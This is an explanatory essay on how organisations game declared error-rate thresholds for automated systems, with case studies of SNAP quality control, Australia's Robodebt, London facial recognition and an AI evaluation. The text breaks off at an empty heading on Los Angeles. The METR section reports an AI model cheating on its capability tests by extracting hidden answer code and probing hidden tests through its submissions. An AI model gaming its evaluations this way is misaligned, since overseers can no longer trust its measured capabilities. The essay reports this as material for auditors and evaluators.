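# How error-rate thresholds for AI systems can be gamed, and how to tell

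## What a declared error threshold is

A declared error threshold is an organisation's commitment to stop an automated system if its error rate exceeds a limit announced in advance. The organisation calculates the rate by dividing the number of errors it counts by the number of cases the system handled over some period. Once stopped, the system stays off until somebody has dealt with the cause. Some organisations announce a limit voluntarily, while others do so as a result of a legal duty to declare how accurate a system is.

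Software teams use a milder version, in which the service keeps running. Under Google's *Example Error Budget Policy*, a template for teams that run online services, a team halts changes and releases, with some exceptions, once its service has exceeded its allowance of failures for the preceding four weeks. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) describe the usual practice for AI agents as averaging error rates over time and raising an alert when the average crosses a threshold. They don't base this description on a survey, and most of them work for a vendor that has another method to propose. They grant that the practice works for narrow tasks where the inputs are similar and someone can say for certain what the right answer was.

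The operator, which is the organisation that runs the system and reports its error rate, can formally keep its commitment to an error threshold while a fault continues. A fault is a defect that makes the system produce wrong results, whether or not the error rate shows it. An auditor (anyone outside the operating team who checks the reported rate, such as a regulator, a board or an external reviewer) therefore has to examine both the rate and how the operator arrived at it.

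### The parts of the control

Suppose a public agency uses an AI system to decide 10,000 benefit claims a week. The system normally gets 100 of them wrong, an error rate of 1%. The agency has declared that it will halt the system if the error rate over the last four weeks exceeds 2%, or more than 800 wrong decisions out of 40,000.

A fault then affects only self-employed claimants, who make 1,000 of the weekly claims, and raises their error rate from 1% to 21%. They now receive 210 wrong decisions a week instead of 10. The other 9,000 claimants still receive 90 between them, so the weekly total is 300, or 3% of all claims.

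An error rate of 3% exceeds the 2% threshold, so if the fault persists, the agency should eventually halt the system. Whether it does depends on seven decisions made beforehand, including the choice of 2%.

| Part | What somebody has to settle | In the benefits example | Who usually settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | What counts as one piece of work | One decided claim | The operator, through the way it keeps its records |
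| Error | What makes a case wrong, and who finds out | A wrong decision on a claim | The operator, sometimes within limits that a law or an appeal body sets |
| Denominator | Which cases the errors are a share of | All 10,000 claims | The operator |
| Window | The period the rate covers | The last four weeks | The operator |
| Threshold | The rate above which the operator acts | 2% | The operator, or a regulator or customer |
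| Trigger | The rule or decision that turns a breach into a halt | Left open: somebody at the agency has to see the figure and act | The operator's managers |
| Halt | What stops, and until when | The whole system, or its handling of self-employed claims | The operator's managers |

A breach occurs when the error rate, calculated under the declared definitions, exceeds the threshold. Whether a system is in breach depends only on that calculation, so it can be in breach for weeks without anyone halting it. If the rule says a breach occurs when the error rate "exceeds" 2%, exactly 800 errors in 40,000 cases is not a breach, because the rate equals 2%.

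The operator appears often in the last column, for ordinary reasons. It built or bought the system, holds the records, and at first is the only one who can say what a case looks like in the database. In the practice that Google describes, executives, product owners, developers and reliability engineers, all of whom work for the operator, agree on how to define reliability, what level is acceptable and what happens when the organisation misses it.

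An outsider who sets the threshold gains only limited control. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, studied the targets that the British government imposed on England's health service in the early 2000s. One target required ambulance services to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. The share of emergency calls classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% at some ambulance trusts to over 50% at others, a gap that differences in local populations can hardly explain. It was also unclear when the eight minutes began. The bodies being assessed supplied much of the data behind the published ratings, and nobody audited it systematically.

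### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two old observations explain why a number used this way tends to become unreliable. The better-known one is Goodhart's law, whose history the British economist Charles Goodhart recounts in *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s central banks began to guide policy by the money supply, each choosing the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a humorous aside, based on limited empirical observation and no deeper analysis. The most quoted version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist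 Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audit in British universities, *'Improving ratings'*.

In the mid-1970s, Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programmes, proposed a law related to Goodhart's. He held that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the process it was meant to monitor. The claim about distorting the process goes further than Goodhart's law. For example, a police force under pressure over its share of solved crimes may fail to record complaints, which makes the statistic inaccurate. It may also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to old burglaries, including some he did not commit, which makes the justice process itself less fair. Campbell took his evidence seriously but admitted that it was mostly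 anecdotal.

A threshold that leads to a halt is more exposed to both laws than a figure on a dashboard, because more depends on it. Campbell gave the example of Chicago, where the public had little trust in vote counts despite elaborate safeguards, but widely trusted the census, which had few. He thought the public was right, because jobs, money and power depended on the votes, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions until shortly before he wrote.

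Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, derive a similar tendency in a model where people can alter, at a cost, the data used to make a prediction about them. People alter an input more when it has more weight in the prediction and less when altering it costs more. If the cost rises with the square of the alteration, the amount of alteration equals the weight divided by a cost coefficient. A halt threshold puts a great deal of weight on one number, all of it at one point: the benefits agency avoids a shutdown by moving its reported rate from 2.1% to 2.0%, but gains nothing by moving it from 1.6% to 1.5%. The agency can bring a weekly rate of 3% down to 2% by repairing the fault, or by finding a reason to leave 100 of the 300 errors out of the count, which may take one meeting.

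The same step also affects operators who are doing well. Bevan and Hood point out that a target gives anyone who beats it a perverse incentive to let performance slip to the standard. An agency with a 1% error rate and a 2% limit can nearly double its error rate without triggering a halt.

Whoever set the threshold can't be relied on to object to manipulation either. Goodhart adds that authorities often want to show that their targets are being met, and may hold back when they suspect manipulation so they can claim success. An organisation that declares its own threshold is both the authority and the operator.

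Such thresholds can still be useful, because the threat of a halt is a reason to fix faults quickly. The English targets also coincided with large reported gains. The share of patients who spent over four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the reported improvement was genuine, and an auditor has roughly the same problem with any favorable figure.

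### When pressure on a metric does harm

Neither law includes a condition for when it holds. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) look for one in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They write the metric as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the gap between metric and goal, and ask what happens to G as one selects for ever higher values of M. They distinguish a weak Goodhart effect, where pushing the metric further does nothing for the goal, from a strong one, where it harms the goal. Which effect occurs depends on the tail of ξ, meaning how likely very large gaps are.

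Their analysis mostly assumed that the gap is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption and studied two cases. In the first, goal and gap both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the gap. The goal then keeps rising with the metric, even though the correlation between them fades to zero among the top scores. They call this effect benign. In the second, the gap has a heavy tail, so that enormous gaps are rare but not negligible, and the largest gaps tend to come with the lowest values of the goal. Selecting for a high metric then drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the tail is lighter, which is the reverse of the pattern when gap and goal are independent. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing what values the goal takes when the gap is large, as well as how large the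 extreme gaps are.

An error rate is more limited than this because it cannot fall below zero. In the benefits example, the reported rate can understate the true 3% by at most three percentage points, though one point would be enough for the agency. The model also has no adversary, as Majka and El-Mhamdi acknowledge. Anyone reading a threshold can still ask how far the reported rate could drift from the true one under the declared definitions, and whether it would drift furthest in the weeks when the system performs worst. If the operator may reclassify errors at its own discretion, it probably would, because a bad week gives the operator more errors to reclassify and a stronger reason to do it.

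### Gaming, fraud and honest mistake

Gaming a threshold means keeping the reported error rate under it by changing the measurement or the timing without fixing the fault, whether deliberately or not. This definition is broader than that of Bevan and Hood, who define gaming as "reactive subversion" and sort service providers by motive into four types, only the last two of which game. "Saints" report their own failures, and "honest triers" neither advertise failures nor hide them. "Reactive gamers" share the aims of the system but game the targets when they have reason and opportunity. "Rational maniacs" do not share those aims and manipulate data to conceal what they are doing.

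Auditors seldom have evidence about motive, and a case that Bevan and Hood report suggests that they often shouldn't wait for it. In 2001 Britain's National Audit Office found that nine health service trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some of the adjustments came from junior staff following incorrect established procedures and others looked like deliberate manipulation, but the difference had no practical importance for the patients affected.

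What an auditor can do is recompute the error rate with the definitions, denominator and window that applied before the fault began. Say that in the week the fault appears, the benefits agency starts to file 100 of the 300 weekly errors under "incomplete information from claimant". Its reported weekly rate is 2.0%, the recomputed rate is 3%, and the filing rule accounts for the whole difference. If the fault is still there, that is gaming, and the auditor can write it down without a word about anybody's state of mind. (A change of definition can be legitimate, but then it has grounds that would have held without the fault.)

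Fraud also requires proof that someone knew the figure was misleading and intended it to mislead. An honest mistake is an error in applying the declared measure, such as losing a day of data or counting a batch twice. Such mistakes should not lower the rate more often than they raise it, and an operator corrects them when somebody points them out. An error that always lowers the rate, or that the operator leaves in place after it is discovered, is no longer an honest mistake.

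This treats careless operators the same as dishonest ones when deciding whether they kept to their thresholds. Intent may still matter a great deal when deciding what should happen to the people responsible. With AI systems, there may be no intent at all. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco) argues that a model can optimise for the conditions of a test without any human directing it to. If the benefits agency retrained its system only on the claims its reviewers check, the system could improve on those claims alone, and the reported error rate would fall without anyone having planned it.

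A rate below the threshold is therefore compatible with quite different states of affairs. Bevan and Hood list four that look the same from the centre when the figures show a target met. All may be well. The organisation may have done well on what the target covers by neglecting what it leaves out. It may have hit the target and missed the point: in 2005 a voter told Tony Blair that, because family doctors had to see patients within 48 hours, many would not book an appointment further ahead than that. Or it may have missed the target and hidden the fact, through ambiguous definitions or plain fabrication. To find out which of these lies behind a reported rate, an auditor has five places to look:

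1. The error definition, in case the operator has stopped counting some wrong results as errors.
2. The denominator, since extra cases dilute the same errors and an average over 10,000 claims can hide a rate of 21% among 1,000 of them.
3. Harm outside the metric, such as the rent arrears of a claimant whose wrongful refusal went into the count as a single error.
4. The detection delay, which is the time from the start of the fault to the first breach that the rule registers.
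5. The delay after the breach, while the operator checks the figure, disputes it or looks for an alternative to halting.

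## Checking what counts as an error

An operator can lower its reported error rate without changing the system by not counting some wrong results as errors. Suppose the benefits agency, which has 300 wrong decisions a week and a 2% limit, stops counting errors that staff correct within 14 days. Staff correct 40% of errors in that time, so the agency counts only 180 and its weekly rate falls from 3% to 1.8%, even though the system still makes 300 wrong decisions a week.

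The threshold is there to catch faults in the system, and a corrected error is just as good evidence of a fault as an uncorrected one. It may be better, since somebody has confirmed it. A manager could fairly defend this rule by arguing that staff deserve some credit for quick repairs, because a claimant who gets the right money after ten days has lost less than one who waits a year. An agency that wants that credit can publish its correction times separately.

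### How a definition narrows

Many operators also set a tolerance, a size below which an error does not count. Some tolerance is usually sensible, because chasing a discrepancy of a few dollars can cost more than the discrepancy is worth. But a fault can produce many errors just below the limit. If the tolerance is $50 a month and a fault underpays 1,000 claimants by $45 a month each, the agency records no errors while its claimants lose $45,000 a month.

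An operator can also relabel an error as a user's mistake, as expected behaviour or as a request for clarification. Australia's Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, measured both "payment accuracy", which was 95.5% in 2015–16 and took account of mistakes by customers and the department, and "payment correctness", which took account of only the department's mistakes. Both measures are reasonable, and the department explained the difference, but somebody has to decide whose mistake each one was. When a claimant misreads an ambiguous question, both the claimant and whoever wrote the form have made a mistake, and an operator that assigns responsibility itself will be tempted to blame the claimant.

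An operator can keep disputed cases out of the error count for as long as it files them as "incomplete". People mostly dispute decisions they believe are wrong, so these cases probably include a higher share of errors than ordinary cases do. The operator may also control how long each dispute lasts.

Each of these exclusions can be small. If three of them each remove 15% of the remaining errors, 300 errors fall to 184, which is again an error rate of about 1.8%.

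An auditor can start by asking for a list of every status a wrong result can be given, with weekly counts for each. Before the fault, the benefits agency made 100 errors a week, so the 14-day rule would have removed about 40 of them from the count. Now it removes 120 a week. If the number of excluded errors triples in the week a fault appears, the exclusion is removing the evidence of the fault, whatever reason the operator gives for it.

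### SNAP: errors that reviewers argued away

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. State agencies decide who qualifies and how much they receive. Each state's quality-control staff then re-check a random sample of cases and report the results to the Food and Nutrition Service (FNS), the federal agency that oversees the program, which re-checks some of those cases itself. FNS uses both sets of reviews to calculate a payment error rate for each state, covering both overpayments and underpayments. Between 2004 and 2015, FNS paid states over $220 million in bonuses for good rates and charged them almost $27 million in penalties for bad ones.

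The national SNAP error rate reached a record low of 3.2% in 2013. The US Department of Agriculture's Inspector General audited the Food and Nutrition Service (FNS) and eight states, and concluded in September 2015 that the quality control process understated the true rate (*FNS Quality Control Process for SNAP Error Rate*).

Part of its criticism concerned the tolerance, the amount an error had to exceed before reviewers counted it. The tolerance was $25 until Congress doubled it for part of 2009. It went back to $25 that October, and in January 2012 FNS raised it to $50 again on its own authority. In 2014 Congress replaced that with $37, adjusted each year. A $45 overpayment therefore counted as an error at the end of 2011 but not a few weeks later.

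The auditors also thought reviewers applied the tolerance too early. FNS's handbook required reviewers to start by comparing the benefit a household received with the benefit its current circumstances justified. If the difference was within the tolerance, they stopped and recorded no error. If it was larger, they made a second comparison, which left out changes the household had no duty to report.

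Stopping early can hide a real mistake. Suppose a caseworker's mistake gives a household $80 a month too much. The household's income then falls, a change it doesn't have to report but that would entitle it to $60 more. The first comparison shows a difference of only $20, so the reviewer stops before the second, which would have shown the full $80.

In 2012, reviewers across the country stopped after the first comparison in 12,146 of 56,747 cases. USDA OIG could not establish how many of those cases contained an undetected error. It found that when reviewers went on to the second comparison, 16% of cases had an error above the tolerance, averaging $153. Those cases had shown a difference at the first comparison, so the 16% can't be assumed to apply to cases that passed it.

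The handbook told reviewers to record the smaller difference if both exceeded the tolerance. That happened in 1,299 cases, but assuming one dollar per case, the auditors' minimum, the rule lowered the national rate by only about 0.01 percentage points. An auditor who finds a bad rule should also work out how much it changes the error rate.

How the states handled individual errors seems to have mattered far more. Seven of the eight states had hired outside consultants, as had some counties in the eighth, California. The consultants taught quality-control staff not to accept that a case contained an error "until every opportunity to arrive at a correct case disposition has been explored". In practice, a reviewer who found an error looked for something to offset it. One reviewer asked for extra pay slips, hoping that averaging over a longer period would lower the household's income figure,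 and cut an error from $91 to $74. Another worked with a recipient to find prescription costs that the recipient had never reported.

Seven states also sent error cases to a committee or similar group before reporting them to FNS. FNS allowed these committees to plan corrective action but not to reduce the errors in individual sampled cases. One consultant's report listed the outcomes a state should look for: overturning the error, reducing it with an offsetting one, or dropping the review if the handbook permitted it.

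In one state, reviewers' efforts on individual cases lowered the error rate from 3.86% to 3.45%. A committee lowered a rate of 3.45% to 2.91% by reopening 53 error cases and reducing or removing the errors in 16. The matching 3.45% figures suggest that this was the same state. If so, these changes removed about a quarter of its error rate before FNS saw the results.

The states gave extra care only to the error cases. They could reply that they were trying to get each case right, and FNS does encourage extra care in confirming a finding, but rechecking only the errors can only lower the rate. Suppose reviewers find 50 errors in a sample of 1,000 cases. A second look at those 50 clears 10, and the rate falls from 5% to 4%. If the same second look at the other 950 found errors in 2% of them, it would add 19 errors, and the rate would be 5.9%. An auditor should therefore ask whether reviewers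 also recheck a sample of the cases they passed.

It is harder to establish how much the consultants lowered the official rates. Rates in the seven states fell by an average of 55% between the year before they hired a consultant and the year after. Wisconsin's fell from 7.38% to 1.11%. FNS objected that the auditors had not documented other possible causes and had reviewed under 2% of the relevant cases. USDA OIG answered that it had drawn its samples at random and had found no evidence that training or better computer systems explained such sudden drops. Part of the fall may have a simpler explanation, which neither side discussed. A state is most likely to hire a consultant after a bad year, and a bad year is often followed by a better one anyway. I would put more weight on the case notes, where staff recorded what they had tried to do.

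FNS's own reviews support the auditors' main point. By May 2016, FNS had visited 21 states and found only Idaho operating without bias, according to USDA's internal briefing *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Fiscal Year 2015 Quality Control Error Rate*. Its reviewers recorded that managers in two states had directed staff to violate federal rules and that one state had destroyed records. The national error rate for 2014 was 3.66%. FNS's preliminary estimate for 2015, corrected for bias, was between 4% and 7%.

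The Justice Department treated some of these practices as fraud. In 2017 the agencies that ran SNAP in Virginia and Wisconsin each agreed to pay about $7 million to settle allegations that they had reported false quality-control results and collected bonuses based on them. Several other states and one of the consultants settled later. The reviews themselves were slower to change. USDA's *Provisions To Improve the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program's Quality Control System* (2023) was still only a proposed rule eight years after the audit.

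One state's SNAP director told the auditors that bias was "an inevitable consequence of States competing against each other for bonus money". Congress has since put much more money at stake. Under the budget law passed in July 2025, a state with an error rate below 6% pays nothing towards SNAP benefits from fiscal year 2028. Its share of the cost rises to 5% at an error rate of 6%, to 10% at a rate of 8%, and to 15% at a rate of 10%. A state that distributes $5 billion a year would therefore owe $250 million with a rate of 6.0% and nothing with a rate of 5.9%. That $250 million is more than FNS paid in bonuses to all the states together in the decade before the audit. The committee described above moved its state's rate by five times the 0.1-point difference in this example.

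The law also gives states a strong reason to reduce improper payments, which came to $10.1 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to the television station FOX 5 NY. But states still carry out the first review. USDA calls the two-tier system rigorous because it re-examines about half of the 50,000 cases that states review each year. The auditors had wanted FNS to consider doing all the reviews itself or giving them to an unaffiliated third party. FNS replied that this would cost the federal government 16% more and that a study from the late 1980s had found no strong evidence that it would change the error rates, but the auditors pointed out that the study predated the consultants.

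### Robodebt: letters that were not errors

In Australia, officials and their critics argued over whether the word "error" applied at all. From 2015 the Department of Human Services used an automated system, which the public came to call Robodebt, to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it worked. The system took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to explain, and it demanded repayment if they did not show that they had reported correctly.

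People with irregular work were bound to look dishonest. Someone might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and truthfully report no income while on benefits for the other half. The system would attribute $1,000 to each fortnight on benefits.

Under the scheme, the department sent about 20,000 letters a week between November 2016 and March 2017, according to Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*, part of a Senate committee's report. By January 2017 the press was reporting many complaints. Victoria Legal Aid recalled that the government first offered reassurance that only 0.16% of cases led to complaints, then conceded that people resolved the matter by supplying information in 20% of cases. Critics called this a 20% error rate. Alan Tudge, the minister responsible, accepted the figure but denied that it was an error rate. In SBS's *Centrelink system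 is working*, he said, "That is absolutely false, this is the system working as intended."

The department made the same argument in a statement quoted by Easton (2017) in *Losing oxygen to leakers and the media, Centrelink's comms fall back*. It said that the first letter was a request for information and that it made no assessment until people had responded. If they updated their details and turned out to owe nothing, the department said, "That doesn't mean the letter was sent in error."

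A Royal Commission later collected the department's internal emails, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission reproduces several from that January. On the 7th, a senior official asked colleagues to think about what data they needed "to prove the system is working" and what data might indicate a problem. On the 8th, she wrote that the first letter was sent "to seek clarification from the customer". She said the department would calculate a debt automatically only if the customer had accepted the tax figures or had not engaged at all. She ended by asking whether she had understood this correctly.

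Officials and ministers offered several figures that month and in the months after it, each with its own idea of what had gone wrong:

| What counted | Figure | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| A complaint | 0.16% of cases | The government's first reassurance, as Victoria Legal Aid recalled it |
| A request for formal review | 1.6% of people with a debt notice | The minister's statement of January 2017 |
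| A debt later reduced to zero | 3.5% of 130,000 debts | The department's submission to an inquiry |
| A person who explained the discrepancy and owed nothing | 20% of cases | The minister and the department, who denied that these were errors |

The 1.6% comes from The New Daily's *Centrelink debt system a ‘success’* (2017) and the 3.5% from HR Career's *FTB debts dwarf robo-issues*. The highest figure is 125 times the lowest. The figures cover different groups of people and different periods, so some of that spread is unrelated to what counts as an error. Even so, an agency with a 2% limit would have met it using either of the first two figures and exceeded it using either of the other two.

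The department's argument had some basis. If a case is a decision that somebody owes money, a letter asking a question is not yet a case. Some people will always have a good answer, and a tax office that queries a return has not necessarily made a mistake. But people who received these letters had 21 days to confirm or update the information, and those who never replied could end up with a debt based on the average. By calling the letters requests for clarification, the department made recipients responsible for finding errors and left the errors they found out of the count.

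The 3.5% also includes only debts that fell to zero. *Minister Reveals 20,000 Incorrect Centrelink Debts* (Albanese, 2017) cites a written answer from the minister showing that, by the end of March 2017, the department had withdrawn 7,456 debts entirely and corrected or reduced another 12,524. (Albanese was an opposition politician at the time, but the numbers are the minister's.) Counting only zeroed debts therefore leaves out the larger group, so a debt that fell from $5,000 to $50 would not have counted as an error.

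Critics had no reliable number either. Martin (2017), in *Centrelink debacle much worse than thought*, argued that the true error rate might be as high as 90%. The department said this figure was "plucked out of the air". Martin was guessing, partly because the department would not publish how many people the system had told they had probably been overpaid.

None of these figures could reveal the fault in the averaging itself. In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging did not comply with social security law. The government later cancelled every demand that rested wholly or partly on averaging and repaid what it had collected. The Royal Commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been flawed from the outset and that its results were frequently inaccurate. Every official figure in the table depended on recipients complaining, appealing or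 supplying evidence, so a person who gave up and paid was counted as a correct result.

### METR: three scores for one model

The definition of an error can matter just as much when nobody is trying to keep a number down. In June 2026, METR (2026), which tests AI models, reported its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR does this by giving the model over 100 coding tasks, ranging from a few minutes of human work to a whole day.

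GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks, and METR detected cheating more often than it had for any public model tested on the same setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. On another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR then had to decide how to count such runs.

METR usually marks runs that involve cheating as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. When it counted the same runs as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. When it discarded them, it had no data left for several of the informative long tasks, and the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR published all three figures and considered none of them a robust measurement.

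A benefits agency can likewise count a disputed claim as an error, count it as a correct decision or leave it out. METR's results differed by a factor of more than 20 although the model's behaviour was the same throughout. Even the 11.3 hours depends on how well METR detects cheating, because any cheating runs it misses still count as successes.

People can disagree about what counts as "cheating". METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task disallows. NIST, the US standards institute, counts any solution that violates the evaluator's intent, even if it breaks no explicit rule, because an unintended shortcut still spoils the measurement. That definition is sensible for testers, but it requires them to know, and preferably to have written down, what the task was meant to measure.

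METR left the choice of definition open. It concluded that the model had not reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, and based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. If three defensible definitions put a system on different sides of a limit, an auditor should likewise look for evidence that does not depend on the definition.

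### When a change of definition is legitimate

Operators sometimes have good reasons to redefine an error. The old definition may have counted duplicates, or missed a kind of harm that nobody had foreseen. An auditor can ask four things about any change:

1. Did the operator record its reason before it knew what the change would do to the rate?
2. Has it applied the new definition to old data as well as new?
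3. Is it reporting the rate under both definitions for a time?
4. Did somebody who gains nothing from a lower rate approve it?

Timing matters because an operator in trouble can find a respectable argument for almost any exclusion. A well-known example from banking is JPMorgan, which replaced a risk model in 2012 while it was over a risk limit. The timing requirement can't be absolute, because operators often discover that a definition is bad only when they see a strange result. In those cases, the judgment has to depend more on the other three conditions.

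Applying a new definition of error to old data shows where the threshold would have been set under that definition. If the benefits agency's staff were already correcting 40% of errors before the fault, the 14-day rule would have reduced the normal weekly count from 100 errors to 60, a rate of 0.6%. The agency originally set its limit at twice the normal rate, which would be 1.2% under the new definition. The faulty week's rate of 1.8% is well above that. The agency avoided a breach because it changed the definition without lowering the threshold to match.

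Reporting both versions lets outsiders see how much they differ, and it takes little work if the operator still has the records. Independent approval is the hardest condition to meet, because the people who understand the definition usually work for the operator.

FNS does moderately well on its 2012 tolerance. It published the new limit in a formal rule two months before it took effect, and cited the earlier increase by Congress as a precedent. But FNS approved the change itself, even though the national rate also measured its own programme. It announced the 2013 rate of 3.2% as the seventh yearly fall in a row, and the statement that USDA OIG quotes contains no adjustment for the doubling of the tolerance during those years. Congress set the 2014 limit, which better satisfies the last condition.

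The states' treatment of individual errors fails completely because it followed no rule that anyone could apply to old data. Staff looked for an offsetting item only after they had found an error, and they looked for a different one in each case.

Robodebt is harder to judge, since the department does not seem to have had a declared definition of error that it could change. Its defence was that the first letter had always been a request for information. Eigenmagic's blog post *When is an error not an error?* claims that officials first described 20% of the letters as "issued in error" and later changed their position. If that is right, the department redefined the word after the result was public, with no independent approval. Even if it is wrong, the department could not produce a definition that predated the dispute, so an auditor would have had no reason to accept the one it offered in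 January 2017. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) did not propose a rule for redefining metrics, but some of its recommendations would create the necessary records. It recommended that the agency document which groups it excludes from compliance checks and the basis for its budget assumptions, and that the government consider a body with the power to audit automated decisions.

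METR does well on this check. It used its standard rule for cheating, without needing to change anything, and published the alternatives beside it. It also had no threshold of its own to stay under. Its weak point is independence, because it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result and understood the review to be about confidentiality, but it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on non-public information. It advises the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

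If a change fails these conditions, the old definition should still apply to the threshold until someone independent has approved a new one. The auditor will need the raw records, including the excluded cases, to recount the errors under the old definition.

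## Checking the denominator and the average

After recounting the errors, the auditor has to check what the operator divides them by. Suppose the benefits agency's system also processes 10,000 routine renewals a week and gets all of them right. If the agency starts counting renewals as cases, its 300 weekly errors are divided by 20,000 cases instead of 10,000, and its rate falls from 3% to 1.5%. It could instead mark every self-employed claim as "pending" while staff look into complaints. That removes 1,000 claims and 210 errors, leaving 90 errors in 9,000 claims, or 1.0%.

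Both changes get the agency under its 2% limit, but counting the renewals is easier to spot. If the agency had always counted them, its normal rate would have been 100 errors in 20,000, or 0.5%, so 1.5% is still three times normal. Setting the self-employed claims aside brings the rate back to the 1.0% the agency reported before the fault, so anyone who only follows the rate over time won't notice the change.

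The agency could defend either change. The system does decide renewals and might get one wrong. Some pending claims really are undecided, so they can't yet be judged right or wrong. An auditor can check whether anyone has acted on a result from the system. If a self-employed claimant has already received a refusal or a reduced payment, the claim counts as a case, whatever its status in the database.

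If some claims remain unresolved, the auditor can calculate the rate twice, first counting them all as right and then all as wrong. With 1,000 of the 10,000 claims pending, the agency has between 90 and 1,090 errors, a rate of 0.9% to 10.9%. The reported 1.0% is therefore no evidence that the agency is keeping to its limit.

### False alerts in London

Police forces that use live facial recognition have long disagreed with their critics about which denominator to use for its error rate. Cameras scan the faces of people walking past, and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. When the software finds a likely match, it alerts officers, who decide whether to stop the person. Dividing the false alerts by the number of faces scanned gives a much lower error rate than dividing them by the number of alerts.

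For the *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, Fussey and Murray (2019) observed six trials in 2018 and early 2019, in which the system produced 46 alerts. The researchers left out three that came before street teams were in place and one that repeated an earlier match. Officers dismissed 16 of the other 42 as not credible and tried to stop 26 people, four of whom got away. Of the 22 people they stopped, the system had misidentified 14.

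That makes 64% of completed stops wrong, and identity checks confirmed only eight of the 42 alerts (19%). Reviewers of a similar trial in South Wales had defined a false positive as an alert that officers judge to be incorrect, which would give London a rate of 38% (16 of 42). That definition excludes the 14 people whom officers wrongly stopped, because the officers had believed the match.

The campaign group Big Brother Watch had compared alerts with confirmed identifications across the country and calculated that 98% of the alerts were false. Others who evaluated the technology replied that the denominator should be the number of faces scanned, which gives a far lower figure because the cameras scan many thousands of faces an hour. Fussey and Murray took neither side and reported only what identity checks had verified. They pointed out that nobody knows whether the 16 dismissed alerts were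 wrong, because no officer checked those people's identities.

The police now report false alerts per face. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), a summary of its annual report, counts ten false alerts among more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025, a rate of 0.0003%. Officers did not stop four of the ten people, spoke to the other six for under five minutes each, and arrested none of them. The force's later *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports 12 false alerts for "last year" and stresses that trained officers review every alert before anyone acts on it.

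There is a good case for using the number of faces scanned as the denominator, because the software can make a mistake every time it searches the watchlist for a face. NIST defines the false positive identification rate as the share of searches for people who are not on the list that return a match anyway. Nearly everyone who walks past a camera is not on the list, so the number of faces scanned is a close substitute for the number of those searches. A passer-by who wants to know how likely the system is to flag them by mistake needs this rate. Unlike the renewals, the extra faces are not padding, because any of them could cause a false alert.

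An officer who receives an alert needs to know how likely it is to be right, which the false alert rate per face doesn't measure. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports that British Transport Police scanned over 500,000 faces at London railway stations from February to July 2026 and got one alert, which was false. The force's false alert rate per face was at most 0.0002%, slightly better than the Metropolitan Police's, even though 100% of its alerts were wrong.

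With a single alert, the share of false alerts can only be 0% or 100%, so it would be unfair to call the software bad because of that 100%. The share also depends on how many people on the watchlist walk past. If none do, every alert is false, however good the software is.

The rate per face also depends on the size of the watchlist. According to NIST, when the chance of a false match is the same for everybody, the rate equals that chance multiplied by the number of entries on the list. Doubling the list therefore doubles the false alerts per face. The lists in the six trials ranged from 306 to 2,401 entries, so comparing two deployments fairly requires knowing the size of each list.

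A change of denominator does not seem to explain the Metropolitan Police's improvement. South West Londoner, citing deployment records, puts the rate of false alerts at 87.5% in 2020 and 0.56% in 2025, and both figures can only be shares of alerts. Big Brother Watch (2025) now objects that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. But the watchlist also includes people under court-imposed conditions, such as registered sex offenders, and an alert that correctly identifies one of them is not false on either denominator. Whether officers should be looking for them this way is a question about the list's purpose, which error rates don't measure.

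The choice of denominator can determine whether a system breaches a declared threshold. If a force promised to halt the system when false alerts exceeded 1% of faces scanned, it could send 30,000 false alerts in three million scans without breaking its promise. British Transport Police received only one alert, which was false, so it would easily have met that limit but would have broken a limit of 1% of alerts.

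### Stolen-car alerts in Los Angeles

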